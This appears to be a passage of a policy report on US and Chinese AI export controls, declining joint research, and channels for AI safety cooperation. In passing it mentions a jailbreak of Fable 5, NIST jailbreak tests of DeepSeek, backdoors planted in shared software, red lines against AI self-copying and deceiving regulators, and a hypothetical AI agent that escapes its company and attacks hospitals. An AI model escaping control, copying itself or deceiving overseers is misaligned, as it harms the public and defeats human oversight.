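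Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its statement gives a specific technical account that other researchers could check. The letter, by Anthropic's description, gave no details of the government's concern. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after its security review, as Miller reported. This could mean that Anthropic repaired a serious flaw or that officials had overestimated a minor one.

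The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Read literally, the order also barred the institute's foreign staff from accessing the model just when an independent check of the jailbreak would have been most useful.

#### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Harvard Law Review essay says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreign user prompts its model and receives a reply. The user does not get the weights or source code, so under the ordinary definitions the company has not transferred its model. BIS's old guidance on cloud computing supports the same conclusion.

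A model's reply might itself contain controlled technology, such as detailed help with developing a chip, in which case the company has arguably released that technology to whoever reads the reply. This argument would support controls on certain answers, but it is hard to apply to every conversation with a model, because a poem or a cake recipe contains no controlled technology. Commerce may not have needed it to apply that broadly, if the powers it cited allow it to require a license for access regardless of the model's output.

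Greenberg Traurig advises clients to check their internal tools and automated workflows for restricted models, because a foreign employee might access one unknowingly.

### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Chinese officials added the kind of personalized recommendation technology that the app relies on. In July 2025, they added battery and gallium technologies and removed traditional Chinese architecture, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

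The next revision is mostly about AI. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

Chinese law bans the export of technologies classed as prohibited and requires a license to export those classed as restricted. To export a restricted technology, a company first applies for a letter of intent, which it must have before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign side. After signing a contract, it applies for the license.

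The ministries want to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. According to Xinhua, the prohibited group includes AI-driven techniques for generating and mutating malicious code. The restricted group includes AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists two more prohibited items: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents for settings such as national defense.

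Safety researchers who study cyberattacks would be the most exposed to the controls. To test whether a model can write malware or find flaws in a browser, a team needs software that prompts the model to try, runs the results and scores them. A good test can be hard to distinguish from the controlled technology. Robustness work on image classifiers looks much less exposed, and the commerce ministry says the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export.

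#### Three tests for large models

The draft reportedly restricts the technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it;
- it has 2 trillion parameters or more;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world.

The Associated Press report confirms the 2-trillion-parameter figure and refers more loosely to "certain world-leading capabilities". It notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that figure, although the draft names no models.

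Some models would meet the parameter test but not the compute test. Engineers estimate training compute as about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in training. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token reaches the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still meet the parameter test.

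The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A developer can count a model's parameters before release, but the model's place in the top ten depends on its competitors and on which ranking officials use. Whether it needs a license could therefore change within a few months.

China proposed the figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, which BIS had also used for closed weights, a month before the United States removed it.

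#### Open source and access from abroad

Announcement No. 48 does not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. The ministry treats the first release of a restricted technology as an export but offers an automatic license, which it says will be issued almost as soon as the exporter files. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would get the same treatment.

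The ministry is also clearer than its American counterpart about access to models. Its spokesperson explained that the controls apply when a restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface does not receive the technology, so no license is needed. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. If the Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad, it may be able to get an automatic license.

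Unlike BIS's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese proposal was published and open for comment for a month. The ministry presented the AI controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the same list includes large-scale polysilicon production, so part of the purpose is probably to protect China's commercial lead.

#### The duty to register

One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register on a ministry website before they export any technology in the draft, including technology that the ministries want to prohibit. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by that date. It applies when someone transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or sells control of its owner to a foreigner. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

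The form asks who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much money is involved. In its published answers to reporters, the ministry said the purpose was to learn about demand and guard against risks. The rule requires a report rather than approval, but the ministry will know about a transfer before it happens.

The comment period closed on 15 November, but the thresholds could change before the catalogue is final. The announcement gives no date for the final version, and registration continues until it takes effect. The 2025 revision took about six months from draft to final text, and a similar pace would put this one in the spring of 2027.

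### What a safety researcher may send abroad

The two systems treat many of the same materials differently. The American column below covers transfers to China, and the Chinese column shows the rules that would apply if the draft became law unchanged.

| Material | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | No license if published or on its way to publication | No license once published, but a first release of restricted technology may need an automatic one |
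| Evaluation code | No license if public, and usually none if private, unless the recipient is listed | Usually no license, but tools that find software flaws may need one and malware generators may be banned |
| Unpublished weights | Probably no license, unless the recipient is listed or BIS has sent a notice | License if the model meets one of the three tests |
| Access through an interface | Usually no license, but BIS required one for two models in June 2026 | No license |
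| Private advice | No license if it draws on public knowledge, but unpublished know-how can be an export | Unclear if it conveys restricted technology |

US and Chinese written rules differ most on unpublished weights. Now that the 2025 classification is gone, BIS has no published control specifically for model weights, so an American laboratory could probably send a large closed model to an unlisted Chinese university. Few would try, because the weights are valuable and BIS could stop the transfer with a letter. A Chinese laboratory would know in advance that it needed a license, at least under the first two tests.

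Both countries exclude published papers from export controls, but the American exclusion starts earlier. It protects a draft as soon as the author sends it to a co-author with the intention of publishing. The Chinese wording refers to technology that has "already" become public. A Chinese author who emails a foreign colleague an unpublished method for finding software flaws with AI might therefore need a license, even if the method will appear at a conference three months later. The automatic license for joint research may remove the need for a separate one, depending on how the final rules define such research. The university's secrecy review applies in addition to any license requirement.

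Withholding evaluation code for good reasons raises a similar problem. A team might keep its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. In the United States, private questions do not qualify for the exclusion for published work, so the team would need a license to share them with Zhipu, which is on the Entity List.

The law is least clear about private warnings. In both the United States and China, a researcher who publishes a flaw has a firmer legal position than one who reports it only to the people able to fix it. Suppose an American finds that an orange and black pattern hides vehicles from a vision model that Beihang built. The American can post the pattern on a public website without a license, but sending it only to Beihang's engineers, so that they can retrain the model before anyone exploits the flaw, could count as exporting technology to a listed university.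 A Chinese researcher who privately explained a restricted method to an American would face similar uncertainty, because China's rules on technology exports cover "technical services" but were written with commercial deals in mind.

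## What the restrictions have done to joint research

For decades American and Chinese scientists wrote more and more papers together, but the number began to fall in 2019. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the peak for critical technologies in that year and notes that the United States is still China's largest research partner. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union* (2022) reports a smaller drop in joint papers by Chinese and European scientists.

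The fall in joint papers began before the pandemic and was steeper for the United States than for Europe, so politics probably played a part. Some of the fall may only reflect changes in the posts that scientists list on their papers. An author with posts in both countries can make a paper count as joint even if no colleague abroad worked on it, and the number of such authors also dropped. Once American officials began looking for undisclosed Chinese posts, scientists had good reason to resign from them or stop listing them. If scientists only stopped listing these posts, the count would fall even though nobody had stopped working together.

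### Two American campaigns

Most research on this question concerns two campaigns that began in 2018. In August of that year, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the NIH's investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, about 90 percent of them over links with China.

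In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which it described as a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese posts or income. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen were charged. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

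The department ended the initiative in early 2022, but the funding agencies carried on. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 others over foreign affiliations between 2019 and October 2023.

These campaigns mostly punished researchers for hiding a partner, whereas the Pentagon now refuses to fund joint work with named institutions. Estimates of what happened after 2018 are therefore only a rough guide to the effect of the current lists.

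### Measuring the effect of the NIH investigations

Jia and colleagues studied whether the investigations hurt scientists with Chinese partners in general, including the great majority whom nobody investigated. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy should not have affected. Comparing only the affected scientists' work before and after 2018 would not have isolated the effect of the investigations, because newer papers have had less time to gather citations and the pandemic disrupted laboratories everywhere.

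The affected group was 35,140 American medical and life scientists who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had worked with foreigners but not with anyone in China. The table gives the average number of citations to the papers a scientist published in one year.

| Earlier foreign co-authors | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Second figure as a share of the first |
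|---|---|---|---|
| At least one in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38.4% |
| Only in other countries | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42.0% |

If there had been no investigations and citations had shrunk at the same rate in both groups, the scientists with Chinese partners would have had about 161 citations (383.8 × 0.420) in the later period. They had 147, and this gap of about 9 percent is the estimated effect. The comparison has to use rates because the scientists with Chinese partners started with more than three times as many citations as the other group, so they would lose more citations even at the same rate of decline.

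In their full analysis, Jia and colleagues also adjusted for each scientist's usual output, earlier productivity and ethnicity. Citations fell by about 10 percent, while the number of biomedical papers fell by only about 2 percent. The researchers could not tell whether the work had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite it.

The method assumes that the two groups would have kept pace without the investigations. They did keep pace in the years before, which supports the assumption. The pandemic is a bigger worry, since it covers two of the three later years and China's pandemic restrictions were unusually strict. But the gap had already opened in 2019, and it was wider in fields that depend more on NIH money, which the pandemic does not easily explain.

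Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the damage spread beyond the people under investigation. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely shut down the laboratory. Others were free to keep their Chinese partners but feared that any mistake on a form would bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between federal money and the partnership.

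### Less money and different topics

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more widely. It compares 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all outside China. After 2018, the first group's annual federal funding was 17.5 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second group's.

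It also moved further from its usual subjects. Li and colleagues measured this by checking whether an author's new papers cited the same journals as the old ones. Chen switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists often changed topic before winning any new grant, so new grants alone do not explain the changes.

Scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average than those who didn't, but in politically sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware they lost more. These results are not a safe guide to whether a scientist should switch, because scientists chose for themselves, and those with the most to fear in a sensitive field may have been both the most likely to switch and the most likely to lose money.

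Grant records do not show whether agencies rejected these scientists or the scientists stopped applying. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of this group, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake in their paperwork, and 66 percent worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

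The survey probably overstates the fear. Xie and colleagues ran it on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. They had no list of all such scientists to sample at random, and people with a grievance had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this bias and respondents' tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Scientists who want to avoid grants may also still apply for them, and nearly all of those who planned to keep applying said they needed the money for their research.

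### Researchers in China

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) followed 23,662 researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors and compared them with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. This comparison helps account for the effects of the pandemic, because China's closed borders cut off both groups from their foreign partners.

The researchers who had relied on American co-authors soon found others, but less accomplished ones, judging by their past citations. The number of papers these researchers published barely changed, but their citations fell by about 6 percent and their papers in the top 5 percent of journals by about 9 percent. The most cited researchers lost the most, probably because an excellent partner is harder to replace.

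Chinese researchers became less likely to publish with Americans they had known for under five years, and slightly more likely to publish with those they had known for longer. If that pattern continues, joint research could shrink for many years as longtime partners retire, even without further restrictions.

Aghion and colleagues also estimate that, without the restrictions, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, rather than the actual 60,000 or so. This estimate is much weaker than the comparison, because it depends on the assumption that the restrictions caused the whole decline in joint papers after 2018. The comparison is also imperfect, in that the two groups often did not move in parallel before 2018 unless Aghion and colleagues adjusted for differences such as field and seniority.

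By contrast, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found no significant drop in output among researchers in China who had relied on American science. But they defined reliance by citations to American papers rather than by collaboration, and their data stop in 2019. The two results may both be right, since a Chinese scientist can keep reading American papers after losing an American collaborator.

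American policy is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline. Flynn and colleagues note that in March 2020 China's government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. According to the Quincy Institute, China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 had a separate program for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have no separate section on it. The comparison with Europe should remove the effect of any Chinese policy that discouraged all foreign ties equally, but not the effect of Chinese officials telling researchers to avoid Americans in particular.

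### Students and scientists who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues also studied where people train and work, using about 129,000 public CVs of doctoral students. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 percent less likely than others to enter an American doctoral program, and the drop was larger among graduates of top universities. More of them went to other English-speaking countries rather than staying in China.

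The CVs come from a website where academics post their own records, so they overrepresent people with successful research careers. Software estimated each person's ethnicity from their name, which is bound to produce some errors.

The evidence on established scientists is less clear. Xie and colleagues tracked changes of address in 2.3 million papers and found that Chinese-born scientists were returning to China faster after 2018. But the number of returnees had been rising for years as China spent more on research, and by 2018 it was already at least three times its 2005–2010 level. The study also had no comparison group, and returnees were a very small share of all the Chinese scientists in the United States.

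One of them was Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision center at UCLA and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article thanked President Trump for sending such people home. The article shows how the China Initiative looked in China, but it is poor evidence of why Zhu left.

Flynn and colleagues found that scientists of Chinese descent in the United States published about 8 percent fewer papers after 2015 than similar peers. Most surprisingly, the drop was about the same for those with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses. It was smaller, but still clear, for people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom were probably born in America.

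These changes began in 2016, two years before the formal campaigns. Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to perceived hostility, starting with that year's presidential election. Professors who depended on Chinese doctoral students may also have published less because fewer students came. Jia and colleagues saw no gap before 2019, perhaps because they grouped scientists by their collaborators rather than by ethnicity. If Flynn and colleagues are right about the cause, a narrower rule or a clearer form would repair only part of the damage.

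### Universities on the Entity List

The effect of putting a particular university on a government list is harder to isolate. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, gathered about 360,000 papers by the Seven Sons of National Defense, all of which are on the Entity List. The number of papers these universities wrote with American institutions grew until 2019 and then dropped sharply, while the number they wrote with partners in other countries kept growing through 2023.

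Something specific to the United States evidently caused the decline, but the timing does not fit the Entity List well. Beihang University had been on the list since 2001, and the group's work with Americans still grew for more than a decade. The United States added the two Harbin universities in mid-2020, about a year later than Lu and Xiao state and after the decline had begun. The list also does not forbid joint papers. Lu and Xiao mention that more of these universities' students and staff were failing to get American visas, which could explain part of the drop. They call their findings preliminary and have not yet tried to measure cause and effect.

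Published papers can't yet show the effect of the Pentagon's July 2026 list, because a project abandoned that summer might not have produced a paper until 2027. In NTU's *Fudan targeted as universities become casualties of the tech war* (2026), Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore suggests that the political climate around such lists may matter more than what they forbid. The results for scientists with no Chinese ties support that view.

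### Joint papers on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors of American researchers in AI safety specifically. China overtook Britain as American researchers' largest foreign partner in 2017 and was still first in 2022. Most American safety papers had no foreign author. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete.

The China Initiative therefore did not end joint safety research, but it may have reduced it. China could have stayed in first place while the number of joint papers fell, as long as Britain remained behind. The data also end before large language models drew many new people into the field, and well before the Pentagon listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

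Even complete figures might not reveal a moderate effect. Suppose American and Chinese researchers write 50 safety papers together in a typical year. Chance would often move that number up or down by about seven. A 10 percent fall, like the one in medical citations, would be five papers, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

The medical estimate may not apply to AI safety. AI researchers depend less on a single funder than medical researchers do. Some of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed relied on laboratories and machines in China, but a safety researcher testing a vision model for hidden triggers may need only code, pictures and some computing power. A Chinese partner is therefore easier to replace, so each researcher could lose less, but the partnership is also easier to give up.

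Two findings concern fields close to AI. Li and colleagues report that the scientists who stopped publishing altogether were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and physics. In Xie and colleagues' survey, engineers and computer scientists were more inclined than others to avoid federal grants, apparently because they were more afraid. Neither study reports separate results for AI or AI safety.

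A proper test would follow American safety researchers who had written with Chinese colleagues before 2018 and compare them with others who had written only with, say, British or Canadian colleagues. It would need a fixed definition of safety research, since otherwise a paper on reliable image classifiers might count as safety one year and as ordinary computer vision in another.

Safety methods can also cross borders without joint papers. Researchers talk at conferences, answer one another's emails and reuse public code, none of which appears in a list of authors. A company can connect researchers in different countries too. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. A database could record such a paper as purely Chinese or purely American, depending on how it treats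 the authors' addresses.

Political tension also seems to affect how much researchers read each other's papers, which they can do without ever meeting. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2015, research teams in China cited American papers less, relative to British ones. The share of their references to recent American work fell by about 10 percent. American teams cited Chinese work about as often as before. These figures cover all of science and engineering, but if they hold for AI safety, some Chinese engineers are paying less attention to American safety findings that anyone can download.

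### Lost collaboration as a goal

Critics describe all this as a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activities out of fear. Supporters of the restrictions can see the same numbers as a success. ASPI reads the fall in joint technology research as a sign that policies to protect research are working. CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that cutting China's access to advanced research may be desirable for security regardless of its other effects, but urges policymakers to consider what the United States would lose. The House committee that counted Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners would presumably welcome a lower count.

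Supporters of the restrictions have a point. If an American laboratory stops helping one of the Seven Sons with target recognition, and a paper goes unwritten as a result, the policy has worked as intended. Someone who wants to slow Chinese science in general could even welcome what Aghion and colleagues found, though they note that affected American researchers suffered about as much as affected Chinese ones.

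The effects on people whom no policy was meant to reach are much harder to defend. Nobody has argued that American security improves when a chemist with a Chinese surname and no Chinese partners publishes less. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, as director of the NIH, acknowledged that government actions had "unintended consequences" for Asian American and Asian researchers, who might feel targeted.

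Most of the lost work falls between these two cases, and the studies do not show which case it is closer to. Jia and colleagues counted a co-author at a Chinese children's hospital the same way as one at a military medical school. Comparing the decline at institutions with known defense ties to the decline at others would give a better idea of how much of the loss officials intended.

None of these studies measures how much espionage the restrictions prevented. A spy can copy unpublished code without coauthoring a paper, so theft could continue even as joint papers disappear. A database of papers also wouldn't record any know-how that stayed in the United States because a partnership ended.

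Criminal cases are not a much better measure. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued that the initiative had turned up too little illegal activity to justify it and very little evidence that anyone had transferred trade secrets. That is a fair criticism of the prosecutions, but it does not show how many people they deterred.

The harm is easier to see. According to Xie and colleagues, students from China earned about 17 percent of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, and roughly 87 percent of such graduates have stayed in the United States. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues that a more closed country would have to spend heavily to replace the students and young researchers who came when it was open, but sees little sign that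 the United States is doing so.

The Pentagon could help settle the argument by publishing the damage assessments it ordered after the House committee's report. If they show that joint projects often helped the PLA, a 10 percent fall in citations might be worth accepting.

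## How rival states cooperate on AI safety despite the barriers

Rival states can cooperate on AI safety without writing papers together, for example by agreeing on a definition, endorsing the same declaration or warning each other about an accident. Most of these steps take much less trust than running a joint laboratory. How much trust a project needs depends largely on what each side has to reveal.

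### Four risks of working with a rival

Someone who helps a rival make AI safer may help it in other ways too. Bucknall and colleagues break this worry down into four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help the rival more than one's own country, a particular concern for whichever country is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in the computer networks that researchers study to estimate what an AI attack could do.
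- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system. Suppose two countries promise to announce any model they train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An inspector finds that a data center ran 10,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The inspector can then calculate that the center performed at most 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, without seeing the model or its training data. The developer learns nothing new about its model from such a check, so the check is unlikely to make AI more capable.

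Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed planes over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Despite the treaty's careful design, the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Verification also carries risks. An inspector inside a data center sees its security systems, and a partner that helps build the verification tool could plant a flaw that lets its own country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

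Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule on when a developer must test a model. They mostly record what both sides already know, and writing one doesn't require access to the other side's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies use standards to favor their own industries.

For rival states, sharing a computing cluster is riskier than sharing software for running tests. Researchers could use the cluster for safety experiments, but someone could also train a dangerous model on it. The British government's AI Security Institute already gives away its testing software.

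Testing AI models jointly can show a rival how to improve its own, because testers must get a model to perform at its best to learn how much harm it could do. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some products. A rival could copy a similar technique from a joint test. Testing whether a model gives biased or false answers reveals much less about such techniques.

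Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against cooperating on the latter two. They based this ranking on argument rather than measurement and did not set out to weigh the benefits. Protocols may be low in risk partly because they commit the parties to little.

### The ranking under today's rules

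The Pentagon's ban on funding joint research depends on who the partner is, so it applies equally to research on checking training compute and research on targeting systems. Officials can defend this approach because a partner's identity is easier to verify than a project's topic, and researchers can describe almost any project as safety work. But the ban does not let officials favor the least risky kinds of cooperation.

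Under the current rules, protocols are the easiest thing for rival states to cooperate on, because experts can draft them from published work without a Pentagon grant or controlled technology. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Biden administration also created exemptions allowing American companies to work with Chinese organizations on standards.

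Verification is harder to classify. Two teams can develop a software method on public models and publish everything, but an American engineer may need an export license to explain the design of a chip that records its own use to a Chinese partner. The Chinese partner would have to worry that the layout of a data center is a state secret or falls under the Anti-Espionage Law. Strict rules therefore cover part of an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for cooperation.

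Legal restrictions on infrastructure and evaluation mostly match their ranking. A shared cluster in China would need licenses for its advanced chips. An American team needs a license to send private test code to Zhipu, and China's draft catalogue would restrict AI methods for finding software flaws. Tests for bias face few such obstacles.

### What scientists have agreed

The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. They have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Diplomats call such talks "Track II" because the participants do not represent their governments.

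Participants at the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing the following March, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators. In Venice that September they backed joint work on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked developers to show that their systems would stay under human control.

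These statements show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on how to describe the dangers of AI. The statements don't bind any government or company, and scientists who accept invitations to such meetings are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, employs some of the researchers behind both papers on cooperation discussed above, who therefore have an interest in cooperation looking feasible.

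In 2025 Singapore also hosted researchers from American AI companies, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others, who agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. Choosing the same priorities is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, because each laboratory can then work on them separately in its own country.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio leads an international group of experts who summarize the published evidence, and 30 countries, including both rivals, took part in the interim edition of May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report gives officials in Washington and Beijing a common account of what researchers know without requiring anyone to share unpublished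 work. But the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, so politics can limit cooperation even on a review of published research.

Research security rules can also discourage unofficial talks. The Pentagon's listing of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy does not forbid the center's talks with American experts, but an American university that the Pentagon has just audited may not want to host the next round.

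### Safety institutes that barely meet

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and that November ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network that does not include China. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The next month, the United States added one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to the Entity List.

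There is no public sign that the American and Chinese bodies regularly test models together. The American center at NIST has tested Chinese models on its own, which it can do because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from that result, but the center published it as part of a warning against Chinese AI, which is a poor way to start a technical conversation.

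### Government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. Diplomats and security officials led both delegations. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They planned further rounds, but none followed before President Biden left office.

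Talks resumed through a different part of government. Before President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, a commentary from Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now handling AI. Their frequent meetings make this a stable channel, but the commentary predicted that they would steer talks toward trade matters such as export controls.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. China's commerce ministry called their AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The officials also proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management,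 where both countries are vulnerable.

Two days before that meeting, CNN reported a near miss, later retold in Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). In the spring, during the conflict with Iran, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu suggests that the story prompted the plan for a channel, but its only evidence is the timing, and neither government has made the connection.

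Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. China confirmed it in a short Xinhua bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), which announced a regular AI dialogue, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had promised to build a channel but published no text on how it would work.

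China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking through the dialogue, while insisting on a central role for the United Nations, Xinhua reported. When a journalist asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, the ministry referred the question to the department in charge without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for alerts.

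Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week the Commerce Department tightened controls on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for coordination against AI risks but does not mention the incident channel. Trump used the trip to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working or published results from a November round of the dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

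#### What counts as an incident

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested that rivals could cooperate well on a common definition of an AI incident and on rules for what to share and with whom. They classed this as a protocol, which should make it easier to negotiate than most things.

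The definition of a serious incident will determine how useful the channel is for safety. Suppose Chinese engineers find that an orange and black pattern hides vehicles from a vision model that American drones also use. A channel limited to serious incidents would not cover this safety finding, because nobody has exploited the flaw. If a drone then crashed into a truck painted in those colors, officials might classify the accident as a local matter. An AI agent that escaped from a Chinese company and began attacking American hospitals would clearly qualify, but the warning might come too late to be of much use.

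The cargo ship incident would also have been hard to report, because the United States would have had to tell China that it had just called off a secret operation against a Chinese ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, American officials would have had a strong reason to use the line, to explain that a software error had caused it and not a decision to confront China.

### Military norms

The two countries have endorsed some of the same rules for military AI, but seldom in the same forum. The main summit series on the subject, REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. None of the texts below is a treaty.

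| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Political declaration on military AI, led by Washington | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, Lima | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Summit principles, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
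| November 2026 | Trump and Xi on military AI, Shenzhen | Announced by Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's account |

The call to action in The Hague was general enough for both the United States and China to endorse. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China evidently did not object to that point, so it may have disliked other parts of the blueprint or preferred to deal directly with the United States.

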